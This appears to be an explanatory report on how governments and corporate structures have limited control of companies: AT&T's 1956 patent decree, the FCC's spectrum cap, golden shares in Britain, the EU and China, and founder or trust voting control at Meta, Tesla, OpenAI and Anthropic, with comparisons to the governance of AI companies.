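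The government sued AT&T in 1949. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents at reasonable royalties. But the Defense Department depended on Bell Labs, which had worked on radar and code machines during World War II, and it helped AT&T get the case frozen in 1952, during the Korean War. President Eisenhower's attorney general later invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury," and AT&T offered to license its patents.

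The case ended on January 24, 1956, with a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides had agreed on. The judge heard no testimony and made no finding on whether AT&T had broken the law, as a later opinion in *United States v. Western Electric Co.* (1981) records. The decree had these main terms:

- AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to any applicant except General Electric, Westinghouse and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which already exchanged patents with it.
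- It had to license later patents to any applicant at a reasonable royalty.
- It could not enter any business other than telecommunications.

AT&T kept Western Electric. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" as an antitrust measure.

The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. It was clear which patents the duty covered, because each has a number and a public description, and Congress printed the whole list in 1958. AT&T could still gain by delaying patents past the cut-off date, because it could charge royalties on any issued later. Watzinger and colleagues found that from early 1955, patents AT&T had applied for in 1953 were issued more slowly than those of other companies, which suggests that AT&T was delaying them.

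### What other inventors did with the patents

Watzinger and colleagues measured the decree's effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's old ones. Citations remain a usable measure after the decree because a new patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, even when they are free to use.

The researchers compared each AT&T patent with other companies' patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations by 1949. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because inventors cite a patent less as it ages. The researchers used only AT&T patents from before the lawsuit, so that AT&T could not have chosen them with the case in mind. They matched 4,533 AT&T patents with 70,180 others.

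From 1949 to 1954, inventors cited both groups about equally. AT&T's patents pulled ahead in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960 as the patents expired. The comparison group implies that an average AT&T patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960 without the decree. It received 0.020 more than that:

**0.020 / 0.115 = 17%**

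This is one extra citation a year for every fifty patents, or about 940 over six years if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents. The researchers value the resulting inventions at up to $5.7 billion in today's money, an upper bound that assumes none of them would have existed without the decree.

About 70% of the increase came from individual inventors and small, young companies. Their citations rose by 32%, while those of larger and older companies rose by about 6%, which could be due to chance. AT&T had preferred to exchange licenses with other patent owners, so a newcomer with few patents had little to offer.

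The decree also kept AT&T out of other industries, which might have encouraged inventors there even without free licenses. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA gained nothing from the free licenses but could benefit from the ban. They and a fourth company that already shared patents with AT&T accounted for 12% of citations to AT&T's patents, and the four did not cite those patents more often after the decree. The free licenses therefore seem more likely than the ban to have encouraged inventors.

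Patent owners often object that forced sharing discourages research. AT&T built on its own patents somewhat less, but the decline was smaller than the increase at other companies, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. However, AT&T had little reason to cut research because it was a monopoly whose regulators let it charge prices that gave it a return on its investment. Watzinger and colleagues doubt that its response was typical. A company that earned its money by selling its inventions might cut back much more.

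### Equal terms and the transistor

AT&T had begun to license the transistor, its most important invention, before the decree. Its managers did not want to draw attention to its market power while the lawsuit was pending, so in 1952 they offered licenses to everyone on the same terms. That April, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day course on the transistor, which included a factory visit. Thirty companies then took licenses, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties.

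The royalty was 5% of the transistor's selling price at first and 2% from 1953, and the decree cut it to zero in 1956. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that use of the technology spread rapidly after the standard licences became available but did not increase further when royalties fell. They conclude that standard terms mattered more than the exact price. The transistor was an exceptional invention, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to other cases.

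AT&T's licensees could also read how each invention worked, because a patent has to describe it. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so a duty to give others access to a model would have to specify what the company must hand over.

### Where free patents did not help

About 42% of the free patents concerned telephone equipment, the industry that the government had sued over. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in later inventions in that industry, and their 2020 journal article reports the same pattern. Other companies could now legally make AT&T's telephones, but they had hardly anyone to sell them to, because AT&T's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

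Stanley Barnes, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had warned in 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates would be "only good window dressing," because Western Electric's position was already secure.

The government sued again in 1974 and this time obtained structural separation, a ban on owning two kinds of business at once. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which then had to treat all long-distance carriers equally and could not make equipment. The share of their equipment purchases that went to Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, according to figures cited in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

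Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which AT&T had been active with similar ones in which it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in AT&T's fields than expected from the comparison (margin of error 7% to 31%). The former AT&T companies filed 24% fewer patents, but no fewer important ones. The two studies use different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that sharing a technology does little for competitors if its owner also controls their access to customers.

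### Why the government capped spectrum

A mobile carrier needs the right to use a band of radio frequencies, and it can carry more calls with a wider band, measured in megahertz (MHz). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the airwaves, at first allowed only two cellular carriers in each area. In the mid-1990s it began auctioning licenses for a newer mobile service, which would let more carriers enter.

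Existing carriers had a reason to buy these licenses even if they did not need them. If two carriers each earn $100 million a year in a city and a newcomer would reduce that to $70 million each, keeping the newcomer out is worth $60 million a year to them together. If the newcomer expects to earn only $50 million a year, they can outbid it. In 1994 the FCC therefore barred any company from holding more than 45 MHz of mobile spectrum in one area.

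About 180 MHz was available, so the cap left room for at least four carriers. The FCC measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Four equal carriers score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Some carriers proposed caps of 70 or 90 MHz, which the FCC rejected in its *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999). Applying the index to the most concentrated market that each cap would allow gives:

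| Cap | Largest possible holdings | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 45 MHz | Four carriers with 45 MHz | 2,500 |
| 55 MHz | Three with 55 MHz, one with 15 MHz | 2,870 |
| 70 MHz | Two with 70 MHz, one with 40 MHz | 3,519 |
| 90 MHz | Two with 90 MHz | 5,000 |

The FCC raised the spectrum cap to 55 MHz in rural areas, where it thought few carriers could survive anyway. The higher cap let existing carriers there combine more of their spectrum.

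Customers were more concentrated among a few carriers than spectrum was. In early 1999 the concentration index for mobile customers in Chicago was above 3,300, and the original cellular carriers still had about 86% of customers nationwide. A cap on spectrum kept some available for new carriers to grow, but it could not move customers to them.

The evidence on how many carriers a market needs was mixed. In New York, the average price per minute fell by 18% after the first new carrier arrived and by a further 30% after the second, according to a consultant's study that a trade association submitted to the FCC. Economists working for Bell Atlantic, a large carrier, found that prices fell sharply when a third carrier entered a market but hardly at all with a fourth or fifth. The FCC also cited a theoretical model by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which up to four competitors always form a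 cartel, five do so 22% of the time, and six or more almost never do. Under this model, a cap that guaranteed only four carriers could still result in a cartel, but the FCC did not endorse the model.

### Who counted as a holder

A cap is easy to escape if it covers only the company named on the license. An investor could put 45 MHz in one company and 45 MHz in another. The FCC's attribution rules therefore also counted a license's spectrum as belonging to:

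- anyone with at least 20% of the company's equity, with or without votes;
- the company's officers and directors;
- outside managers who could influence its prices or services, and other carriers that had certain joint marketing agreements with it.

The threshold was 40% for small businesses and rural telephone companies. From 1999 it was also 40% for passive institutional investors, such as banks and insurers, so that carriers could raise money more easily. Once a stake reached the threshold, all of the carrier's spectrum counted toward the investor's total. An investor who owned 20% of a carrier with 30 MHz and 25% of another with 25 MHz in the same city was treated as holding 55 MHz, which was over the cap.

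For stakes held through a chain of companies, the FCC multiplied the percentages. A 40% stake in a company that owned 40% of a carrier counted as 16%, which was below the threshold. But the FCC treated any stake above 50%, or one that gave actual control, as 100%. If company D in the earlier pyramid example had been a mobile carrier, all its spectrum would have counted as the founder's, even though the founder held 6.25% of the cash-flow rights.

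AT&T, by then a mobile carrier itself, wanted the FCC to count only stakes that gave control. The FCC refused, partly because even a passive stake can weaken competition. Suppose a carrier owns 30% of a rival and raises its own prices. If a customer worth $100 in profit leaves for the rival, the carrier gets $30 back through its stake, so it has less reason to keep prices low.

The rules had gaps. Loans did not count, and options to buy shares did not count until the holder used them, although a large lender or a future owner can also influence a company. Until 1999, the FCC counted shares in a trust only for people who could vote or sell them. It then closed that gap by also counting them for the person who set up the trust and for its beneficiaries.

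### From a fixed cap to case-by-case review

In 1999 the FCC gave several reasons for preferring a fixed limit on spectrum holdings to a separate judgment on each deal. It could not hold a quick auction if it first had to study every bidder's effect on competition. Small carriers could not afford long legal fights. The FCC's ordinary review covered transfers of control, so it might never examine a large minority stake in a competitor. If it relaxed the cap wherever a market had enough competitors, carriers would rush to merge before their rivals did, because it might approve the first merger and block the next.

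The same order gave reasons to doubt that the cap was doing much harm. Few carriers had reached it, and only a handful had asked for an exemption, which the FCC could grant to carriers that showed they needed more spectrum.

Two years later the FCC decided to end the cap. Congress had told it in 1996 to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal any that competition had made unnecessary. By 2001 the cap was also starting to restrict large companies. Nobel (2001) reported in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap* that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream had reached 45 MHz in several markets. Nancy Victory, writing for the Bush administration, called for immediate repeal, arguing that competition was vigorous and other safeguards existed.

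On November 8, 2001, the commissioners voted three to one to raise the cap to 55 MHz at once and end it on January 1, 2003. Michael Copps, who dissented, wrote in his *Press Statement* (2001) that almost every wireless industry leader had told him the cap played an important role in the industry's success. He wanted the FCC to act only after a comprehensive finding that repeal was necessary.

Under the new system, the FCC reviewed each purchase of spectrum individually. It later used a "spectrum screen," an amount above which it examined a deal more closely. Companies had needed an exemption to exceed the old cap, but they could exceed the screen if they persuaded the FCC that the deal would not harm competition.

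The trade press expected carriers to use the months before repeal to look for merger partners (Gregson, *FCC to dissolve spectrum cap by January 2003*). After the cap ended, Cingular bought AT&T Wireless in 2004 and Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005, which reduced the number of national carriers from six in 2003 to four. T-Mobile's merger with Sprint in 2020 left three. Under the cap, the merging companies would have had to sell licenses wherever their combined holdings exceeded the limit. But carriers also merged to build national networks and share costs, so the repeal probably explains only part of the consolidation.

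By 2012 the FCC was asking for comments on whether to return to fixed limits, as some carriers and public-interest groups wanted. The practice of counting part-owners' spectrum continued after the cap ended, and *47 C.F.R. § 20.22* applies it to both auction limits and the screen.

The spectrum cap was easy to repeal because repeal took only a majority vote of the commissioners, who had to reconsider the cap every two years. The cap was also fixed while the industry grew. Carriers could reasonably argue for a higher limit because they needed more spectrum for data, but it was hard to tell that need from a wish to keep rivals out. A cap on compute would face the same pressure more often, because the supply of chips grows much faster. The ban that kept AT&T out of other businesses was harder to remove because it was part of a court judgment. It lasted until AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its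 local telephone companies.

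## 1979–2024: Golden shares in privatized and private companies

Courts and regulators used patent licenses and spectrum caps to limit companies from outside. A government can also limit control from inside a company by holding a golden share, which lets it veto specified decisions without owning much of the company. Margaret Thatcher's government, which took office in Britain in 1979, used golden shares widely as it sold state-owned firms to private investors. It wanted private owners to run these firms but also wanted to be able to block a sale that might harm the country, such as a foreign takeover of a defense manufacturer.

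### How one share can block a sale

Every British company has articles of association, which are rules on matters such as how shareholders vote and who may be a director. Shareholders can normally amend the articles with 75% of the votes cast. If a company has a golden share, certain decisions also require the consent of its holder.

Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) create a golden share with a face value of £1, which only a government minister or someone acting for the Crown may hold. Without the holder's written consent, the company may not:

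- close itself down voluntarily;
- sell a quarter or more of its submarine-reactor business or of the whole group, measured by assets, sale price or average profits;
- change certain articles, including those on foreign-held shares, the nationality of directors and the golden share itself.

Without this protection, shareholders who wanted to sell the reactor business could first vote to delete the golden share. Its holder may attend and speak at shareholder meetings, but has no vote and no share of the profits. The golden share has no expiry date, but the government can return it at any time and get its £1 back.

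Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares, and its articles require the government's consent to any sale of its reactor business:

| Shareholder | Shares | Votes | Share of profits | Can veto the sale alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 40,000,000 | 40% | 40% | No |
| Investor B | 35,000,000 | 35% | 35% | No |
| Everyone else | 25,000,000 | 25% | 25% | No |
| Government | 1 golden share | None | None | Yes |

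Investors A and B can together choose the directors and amend most of the articles. But the government can stop the sale of the reactor business even if all 100 million votes are cast for it. The government has no say over matters outside the list, such as who becomes chief executive or whether to build a factory.

A golden share like this one only lets the government block decisions. A minister can use it to stop Rolls-Royce from selling its reactor business, but not to make the company invest in that business. The share also brings in no money, since it pays no dividends and the government can redeem it only for £1.

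A golden share also does not take votes away from anyone. If Meta's rules had required the US government's consent to new classes of shares, the government could have blocked the non-voting Class C shares, but Zuckerberg would still have had a majority of the votes. The people who draft the list of decisions that need consent also have to guess, perhaps decades ahead, which decisions will matter.

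### Britain's vetoes under pressure

Ministers listed eight golden shares in Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, and nineteen in Hansard (1996). Government papers published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation give two reasons for them. Some were meant to keep defense and other strategic companies under British control permanently, while others gave newly privatized companies a few years to adjust before anyone could take them over.

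The temporary shares usually protected a cap on ownership. Jaguar's articles, for example, barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the car maker's shares, and the golden share let the government veto any change to that rule. The golden share was to lapse at the end of 1990 (Hansard, 1986). In 1989, Ford and General Motors began buying Jaguar shares, and Ford's stake reached 13.2%. The trade secretary, Nicholas Ridley, then offered to waive the golden share more than a year early to end the uncertainty about Jaguar's future (Los Angeles Times, *Britain to Drop Rule That Bars Sale of Jaguar*). Ford bought the company. The Labour MP Jeff Rooker accused Ridley of giving it away (Hansard, 1989).

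Britoil, an oil producer based in Scotland, had a stronger golden share, which let the government replace the entire board. In 1982 Nigel Lawson, then energy secretary, told Parliament that the share would be a "most formidable deterrent" to any buyer the government considered unacceptable. BP nevertheless bought about 80% of Britoil's ordinary shares. On February 23, 1988, Lawson, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced that the government would not use its powers as long as BP kept a set of promises, which Hansard (1988) records:

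- BP would raise the two companies' combined spending on North Sea exploration from about £200 million that year to between £300 million and £325 million a year by 1990.
- The takeover would not reduce the total number of employees in Aberdeen and Glasgow.
- At least 50 to 75 senior managers and technical staff would move to Scotland.
- The government and BP would agree on Britoil's chairman and on most of its other non-executive directors.

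John Smith, speaking for the Labour opposition, said that Lawson had handed Britoil to BP "on a plate." Alex Salmond, a Scottish nationalist MP, said that the promised exploration budget was smaller than what the two companies had spent in 1985. Lawson replied that oil prices had collapsed since then.

The Britoil case shows that a government can win concessions from a company by agreeing not to use its veto. Lawson had no power to order BP to explore for more oil, but he could offer not to interfere if it did. The concessions depend on whether the company believes the government would use the veto. Lawson's threat was weak because he thought BP, Britain's largest company, was an acceptable owner.

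### Why European judges rejected most golden shares

Other governments adopted golden shares too. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, examined 104 privatized companies in developed countries and found that 62.5% had golden shares at the end of 1996, using a broad definition that included special powers and ownership limits set by law. British golden shares usually protected a 15% ownership cap, while French ones tended to give ministers wider powers, in some cases over any board decision.

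Ministers liked to keep discretion over when to use golden shares. In Hansard (1995), the Treasury minister George Young said it was "not possible to define in advance" when the government would use them. Such discretion became a problem under European law, which bans restrictions on the movement of capital between member states. The European Commission, which enforces that law, argued that investors might avoid a company if a minister could veto their plans.

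The European Court of Justice accepted this argument in three judgments on June 4, 2002, even for rules that treated domestic and foreign investors alike. But it allowed governments to justify a golden share that did not discriminate by nationality if it met four conditions:

- The share serves a specific public interest, such as energy supplies in a crisis. The state's own financial interests do not count.
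- The government follows objective criteria that companies know in advance.
- The powers are proportionate, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim.
- Companies can challenge the government's decisions in court.

The best-known cases had these results:

| Case | Government's powers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | Limits on foreign shareholders, and approval of stakes above 10% in privatized companies | Unlawful |
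| France (Elf-Aquitaine), 2002 | Approval of large stakes, and a veto over the sale of four subsidiaries | Unlawful |
| Belgium (gas companies), 2002 | Vetoes over pipelines and decisions that conflicted with energy policy | Lawful |
| United Kingdom (BAA), 2003 | A 15% cap on voting shares, and consent to major decisions | Unlawful |
| Germany (Volkswagen), 2007 | Seats on the supervisory board, a 20% cap on votes and a lower threshold for blocking decisions | Unlawful |

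Portugal's limits on foreign shareholders were an easy case because they openly discriminated. The French and Belgian cases are more instructive because both governments wanted to secure energy supplies, an aim the Court accepted.

*Commission v France* (2002) concerned the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. A French decree required investors to get the economy minister's approval before exceeding a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company's shares or votes. It did not specify when the minister would refuse, so investors could not predict the decision. France had offered to require approval only where a purchase might threaten oil supplies, but the Commission considered this inadequate.

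Belgium's golden shares covered the pipelines and other strategic assets of two gas companies, but did not require anyone to get approval before buying shares. Under the strict deadlines described in *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the energy minister had 21 days to oppose a sale of these assets. Two government representatives sat on each board without a vote. If they thought a decision conflicted with energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it, and the decision stood unless the minister did so within eight more. The minister had to give reasons, and companies could appeal to Belgium's highest administrative court.

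The Belgian criteria were imprecise, since the minister could oppose any sale that harmed "the national interest in the energy sector." The powers survived largely because they covered few decisions, expired quickly and left the final ruling to a court.

The British case concerned BAA, which owned Heathrow and six other UK airports. The government redeemed its golden share in October 2003, five months after losing the case, and the 15% cap ended the following July, according to *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by the economics consultancy Oxera.

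Germany resisted for longer. Its law for Volkswagen let the state of Lower Saxony block major decisions with about a fifth of the votes, while blocking them at other German companies normally takes more than a quarter. After the 2007 ruling, Germany removed the voting cap and the government's right to appoint board members but kept the lower blocking threshold. The Commission sued again, but the Court dismissed the case in 2013, so Lower Saxony kept its veto.

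The Court issued 18 golden-share rulings between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two of the arrangements, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute. The briefing cites Benjamin Werner's finding that governments gave up golden shares more readily when other laws protected the same interests. France could still screen foreign investments in energy, and Britain had regulators for water and electricity. A golden share in a European AI company would also have to pass the Court's test. A government would probably find it easier to defend a veto over moving model weights abroad than a general right to approve shareholders.

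### Effects on takeovers and company value

The clearest evidence comes from twelve regional electricity companies in England and Wales, whose golden shares protected a 15% ownership cap and expired together on March 31, 1995. Oxera found that eleven of the twelve merged or had new owners within two years, and that American companies bought seven of them. Ten water companies had similar golden shares, nearly all of which ended in January 1995, but buyers had taken over only four by the end of 2000. Analysts had expected less interest in water companies because these companies had less spare cash and a stricter regulator.

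Investors had known for years when the electricity companies' golden shares would expire, so share prices did not jump on that day. Oxera therefore looked at December 14, 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering a bid for one of the companies, Northern Electric. It measured each company's abnormal return, the change in its share price minus the change in the whole market. Northern Electric's was 10% that day. The other eleven companies averaged 6.6%, although Trafalgar House had not proposed to buy them. Investors apparently expected more takeovers once the golden shares were gone.

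These gains do not show that the golden shares had made the companies less efficient. Some of the premium a buyer pays over the market price is a transfer from the buyer's shareholders to the seller's. Regulation also had a large effect on the companies' value. When the electricity regulator said in March 1995 that he was considering tighter price controls, the companies' average one-day abnormal return was −16%. The government could still prevent takeovers, and in April 1996 it blocked two bids for regional electricity companies over competition concerns.

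Studies of company value disagree. Boardman and Laurin (2000), whose results Oxera summarizes, examined 99 privatized companies from several countries between 1980 and 1995. After accounting for industry, country and other factors, they estimated that a golden share reduced shareholders' three-year returns by 53 to 62 percentage points, so a company that would otherwise have returned 100% would have returned 38% to 47%.

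Golden shares may not have caused such a large loss. British electricity companies had golden shares and still returned 116% over three years, so the estimate depends heavily on separating the effect of the share from everything else about a company. Companies had to disclose golden shares before investors bought in, so investors who disliked them should have paid less at the start, which would not lower their later returns. Either investors underestimated the problem, or governments kept golden shares in companies that differed in ways the study missed.

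*Reluctant privatization* (Bortolotti and Faccio, 2006) compared 141 privatized companies with 141 similar private ones between 1996 and 2000. It measured the ratio of each company's stock-market value to its book value (the assets in its accounts minus its debts) and found that golden shares did not reduce this ratio. Oxera's own comparison of six companies was also inconclusive, since four tended to do worse than similar companies elsewhere and two did better. The European Commission paid for Oxera's study while it was suing governments over golden shares, but Oxera reported these weak results openly. The evidence that golden shares prevent takeovers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make companies less valuable.

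That distinction matters for AI companies controlled by their founders. Nobody can take over Meta without Zuckerberg's agreement, so a golden share that only protected it from takeovers would change little. The share would have to cover other decisions, such as the sale of data centers or model weights, and the British studies don't estimate what that would cost.

### China's 1% stakes in internet companies

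While European governments were giving up golden shares, China was adapting them for private internet companies. Interest has since revived elsewhere. According to the Financial Times' *Golden shares*, the British MP Tom Tugendhat wanted the government to take a golden share and a 25.1% stake in the chip designer Arm. The United States took a golden share in US Steel in 2025, and by 2026 some people were calling for one in AI companies.

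The Chinese version, officially called a "special management share," usually comes with about 1% of a company's ordinary equity. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state groups taking such shares to ask for at least a 1% stake, a seat on the board and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The right to review content can affect what a company publishes every day, whereas a British golden share mostly covered rare events such as takeovers.

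In April 2021, a state-owned company bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The buyer's owners included an investment fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The buyer paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price valued the whole subsidiary at only about $31 million, which suggests the payment was a formality. Wu Shugang, a government official, joined the subsidiary's board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*.

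On January 4, 2023, an entity under the regulator's investment fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. People familiar with the deal told The Irish Times that the regulator wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service, Youku, and its web browser. The subsidiary appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who had the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. The government was also discussing a stake in one of Tencent's main Chinese subsidiaries.

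Much less is known about what these stakes have changed. The law professor Angela Zhang said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the investments in ByteDance and Sina, which owns the social network Weibo, let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and influence content more directly. But the exact rights were unclear in many deals, and board meetings are private. Oster and Osawa reported for The Information that the stakes were also part of a broader effort to supervise social media and news. Chinese regulators could already punish companies for what they published, so it is hard to tell whether a company removes a video because of the director on its board or because it fears the regulator that appointed him.

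## 2004–2026: Founders' votes and the companies that build AI

Golden shares give a government some say in a company that other people control. At several American companies that build advanced AI, the people in control are founders or trustees who can choose the directors despite owning little or none of the company.

Google set the pattern for technology companies when it first sold shares to the public in 2004. It used dual-class shares, which give one class, usually the founders', more votes per share than another. Public buyers got one vote per share, while the founders got ten. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told buyers they wanted to protect Google's long-term plans from outside pressure. Facebook, now Meta, went public with the same ratio in 2012.

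### How 13.5% of Meta outvotes the rest

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends shareholders before their annual meeting, gives the numbers for April 1, 2026:

| | Class A (1 vote each) | Class B (10 votes each) |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 2,196,045,588 | 342,377,716 |
| Shares Zuckerberg can vote | 639,347 | 341,823,978 |
| Shares whose value belongs to him | 0 | 341,823,978 |

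The Class A shares in the second row belong to Biohub, a research organization. Zuckerberg votes them but has no financial interest in them. His share of the profits is therefore his Class B shares divided by all shares:

**341,823,978 / 2,538,423,304 = 13.5%**

For his share of the votes, each Class B share counts ten times:

**(639,347 + 10 × 341,823,978) / (2,196,045,588 + 10 × 342,377,716) = 60.8%**

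More generally, if a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company in shares with *k* votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founder's fraction of the votes is

***kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*)**

With ten votes per share, the founder has a majority as soon as *x* is above one eleventh, or 9.1%.

Other shareholders cannot end this arrangement by voting. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a resolution that asked the board to phase in one vote per share within seven years. A proposal on the same subject failed at the May 2026 meeting. According to Meta (2026), the Class A shares represented there carried 1.76 billion votes and the Class B shares 3.42 billion. Even with every Class A vote, the proposal would have received only 34% without Class B support.

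Zuckerberg's share of the votes shrinks when Meta issues Class A shares and grows when it buys them back. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports that buybacks helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026. But Meta needed its cash for data centers and had bought back no shares for four quarters. Based on the April figures, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion more Class A shares before he fell to half the votes. According to Meta's own filing, it could raise about $700 billion that way.

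When Zuckerberg negotiated the non-voting Class C shares with a committee of independent directors, the committee found that he was "not on the verge of losing voting control," according to *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026). The committee saw California's proposed wealth tax as the largest threat to his control, because he might have to sell Class B shares to pay it, and each Class B share he sells becomes a one-vote share. It first offered non-voting shares only if the tax passed, and only enough to cover his bill. Zuckerberg also wanted protection against similar taxes elsewhere, and he asked why the committee should care about the ratio between his votes and his stake. At one point the committee discussed resigning.

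Under the final agreement, Zuckerberg may sell 20% of his Class C shares at any time, but he can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares, which would reduce his votes. Selling the first 20% would cut his economic stake by a tenth, to about 12.1%, and leave his votes unchanged. The agreement does not stop Meta from issuing more Class C shares, which would reduce his share of the profits but not his votes.

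Union pension funds and other shareholders have sued to stop the plan in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated (Law360, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control," they say (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). Facebook abandoned a similar plan in 2017, days before a trial over it. This time the court agreed to consider a preliminary injunction in early January 2027, before the new shares are due (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Scott (2026) later reported in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* that a trial would follow in April.

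### Alphabet, SpaceX and Tesla

Page and Brin together own about 11.3% of Alphabet and control 52.3% of the votes, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes. Neither has a majority alone. Google created non-voting shares in 2014, so it can pay employees in shares without reducing the founders' voting power.

Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Before the merger, SpaceX told the FCC that Musk had roughly 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. SpaceX paid for xAI in its own shares, so both figures will have changed since.

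Each Tesla share carries one vote, so Musk can get more votes only by getting more shares. In January 2024, when he had around 13% of the votes, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25%. In September 2025 Tesla's board proposed to award him up to 424 million shares, or about 12% of the company, in twelve blocks. He earns them as Tesla's market value rises to $8.5 trillion and the company meets operating targets, including the delivery of a million robots. The board told shareholders that Musk had raised the possibility of pursuing other interests if he did not get more influence. Shareholders approved the award that November with more than 75% of the votes cast.

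Musk can vote each block of shares in the award once he has earned it, but he must wait years before he owns it outright. US law normally taxes restricted shares only at that later date, so he could gain the votes years before he owed income tax on the shares.

A shareholder with a quarter of the votes has close to a veto on some questions, though not control of the company. If the company's rules require two-thirds of all votes for a change and that shareholder is opposed, the change fails when other shareholders with just over 8% of the votes don't vote. Turnout is rarely high enough for the change to pass.

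### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic separate control from ownership in another way. At each company, a body with a public mission has the right to choose directors, regardless of how many shares it owns.

OpenAI began as a charity. When it reorganized in October 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and kept about 26% of a new company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so investors cannot replace the board even though they hold most of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, required that directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and that a committee of the Foundation be able to halt the release of a model. But at the start nearly the same people sat on both boards, so charity trustees who doubted a product launch would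 have to overrule a decision they had supervised as company directors.

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Their special class of shares lets them elect some of the company's directors, and that number was to grow over time to a majority. Anthropic says the Trust selects board members and advises the company on its mission of ensuring a safe transition to powerful AI. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, has joined the Trust.

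Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 tests this design. Issuing ordinary voting shares reduces the voting power of a founder with ten-vote shares, but it does not weaken a right to appoint directors. The design is more vulnerable to amendment. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, investors can now build such a majority by buying shares on the market. This would be expensive, but large funds that already hold shares could also agree to act together.

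### Rules that limit votes directly

The simplest limit is one vote per share. For much of the twentieth century, the New York Stock Exchange generally refused to list companies with unequal votes. It relaxed this policy in the 1980s, when companies that wanted to fend off takeovers could move to rival exchanges. In 1988 the SEC barred listed companies from taking votes away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court struck down that rule two years later because Congress had not given the SEC power over how companies distribute votes. The exchanges then adopted a similar rule themselves, but a company may still list with two classes of shares with unequal votes or add non-voting shares later. Because of the 1990 ruling, a general ban would probably need an act of Congress.

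One vote per share would reduce Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta from 60.8% to 13.5%. It would not change Musk's voting power at Tesla or that of Larry Ellison, who owns about 40% of Oracle in ordinary shares.

An expiry date, or sunset, is a milder limit. The founder keeps the extra votes for a fixed period, often seven years from the first public sale of shares, after which every share has one vote. Some versions let the other shareholders extend the period. A seven-year limit would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes in 2019, before Meta's large purchases of AI chips.

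A voting cap limits the votes that any holder may cast, like the 20% cap that Germany once imposed at Volkswagen. It would restrict Ellison as well as Zuckerberg, but only if it counted related holders together. Nine trusts and companies hold Zuckerberg's Class B shares. The largest holder, CZI Holdings, has 109.4 million of them, which carry 19.5% of Meta's votes. A 20% cap that treated each registered holder separately would therefore not reduce his votes. The attribution rules for radio spectrum addressed the same problem.

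US bank holding law starts from the influence itself. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controls a bank if it has 25% of any class of voting shares or can choose most of the directors. The Federal Reserve can also find that it has a "controlling influence" with less, a phrase that Congress had used in the 1935 law on electricity companies. In 2020 the Federal Reserve published thresholds that tighten as an investor's votes increase. It presumes control, for example, in these cases:

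- An investor has 5% to 10% of the votes and supplies at least 10% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses.
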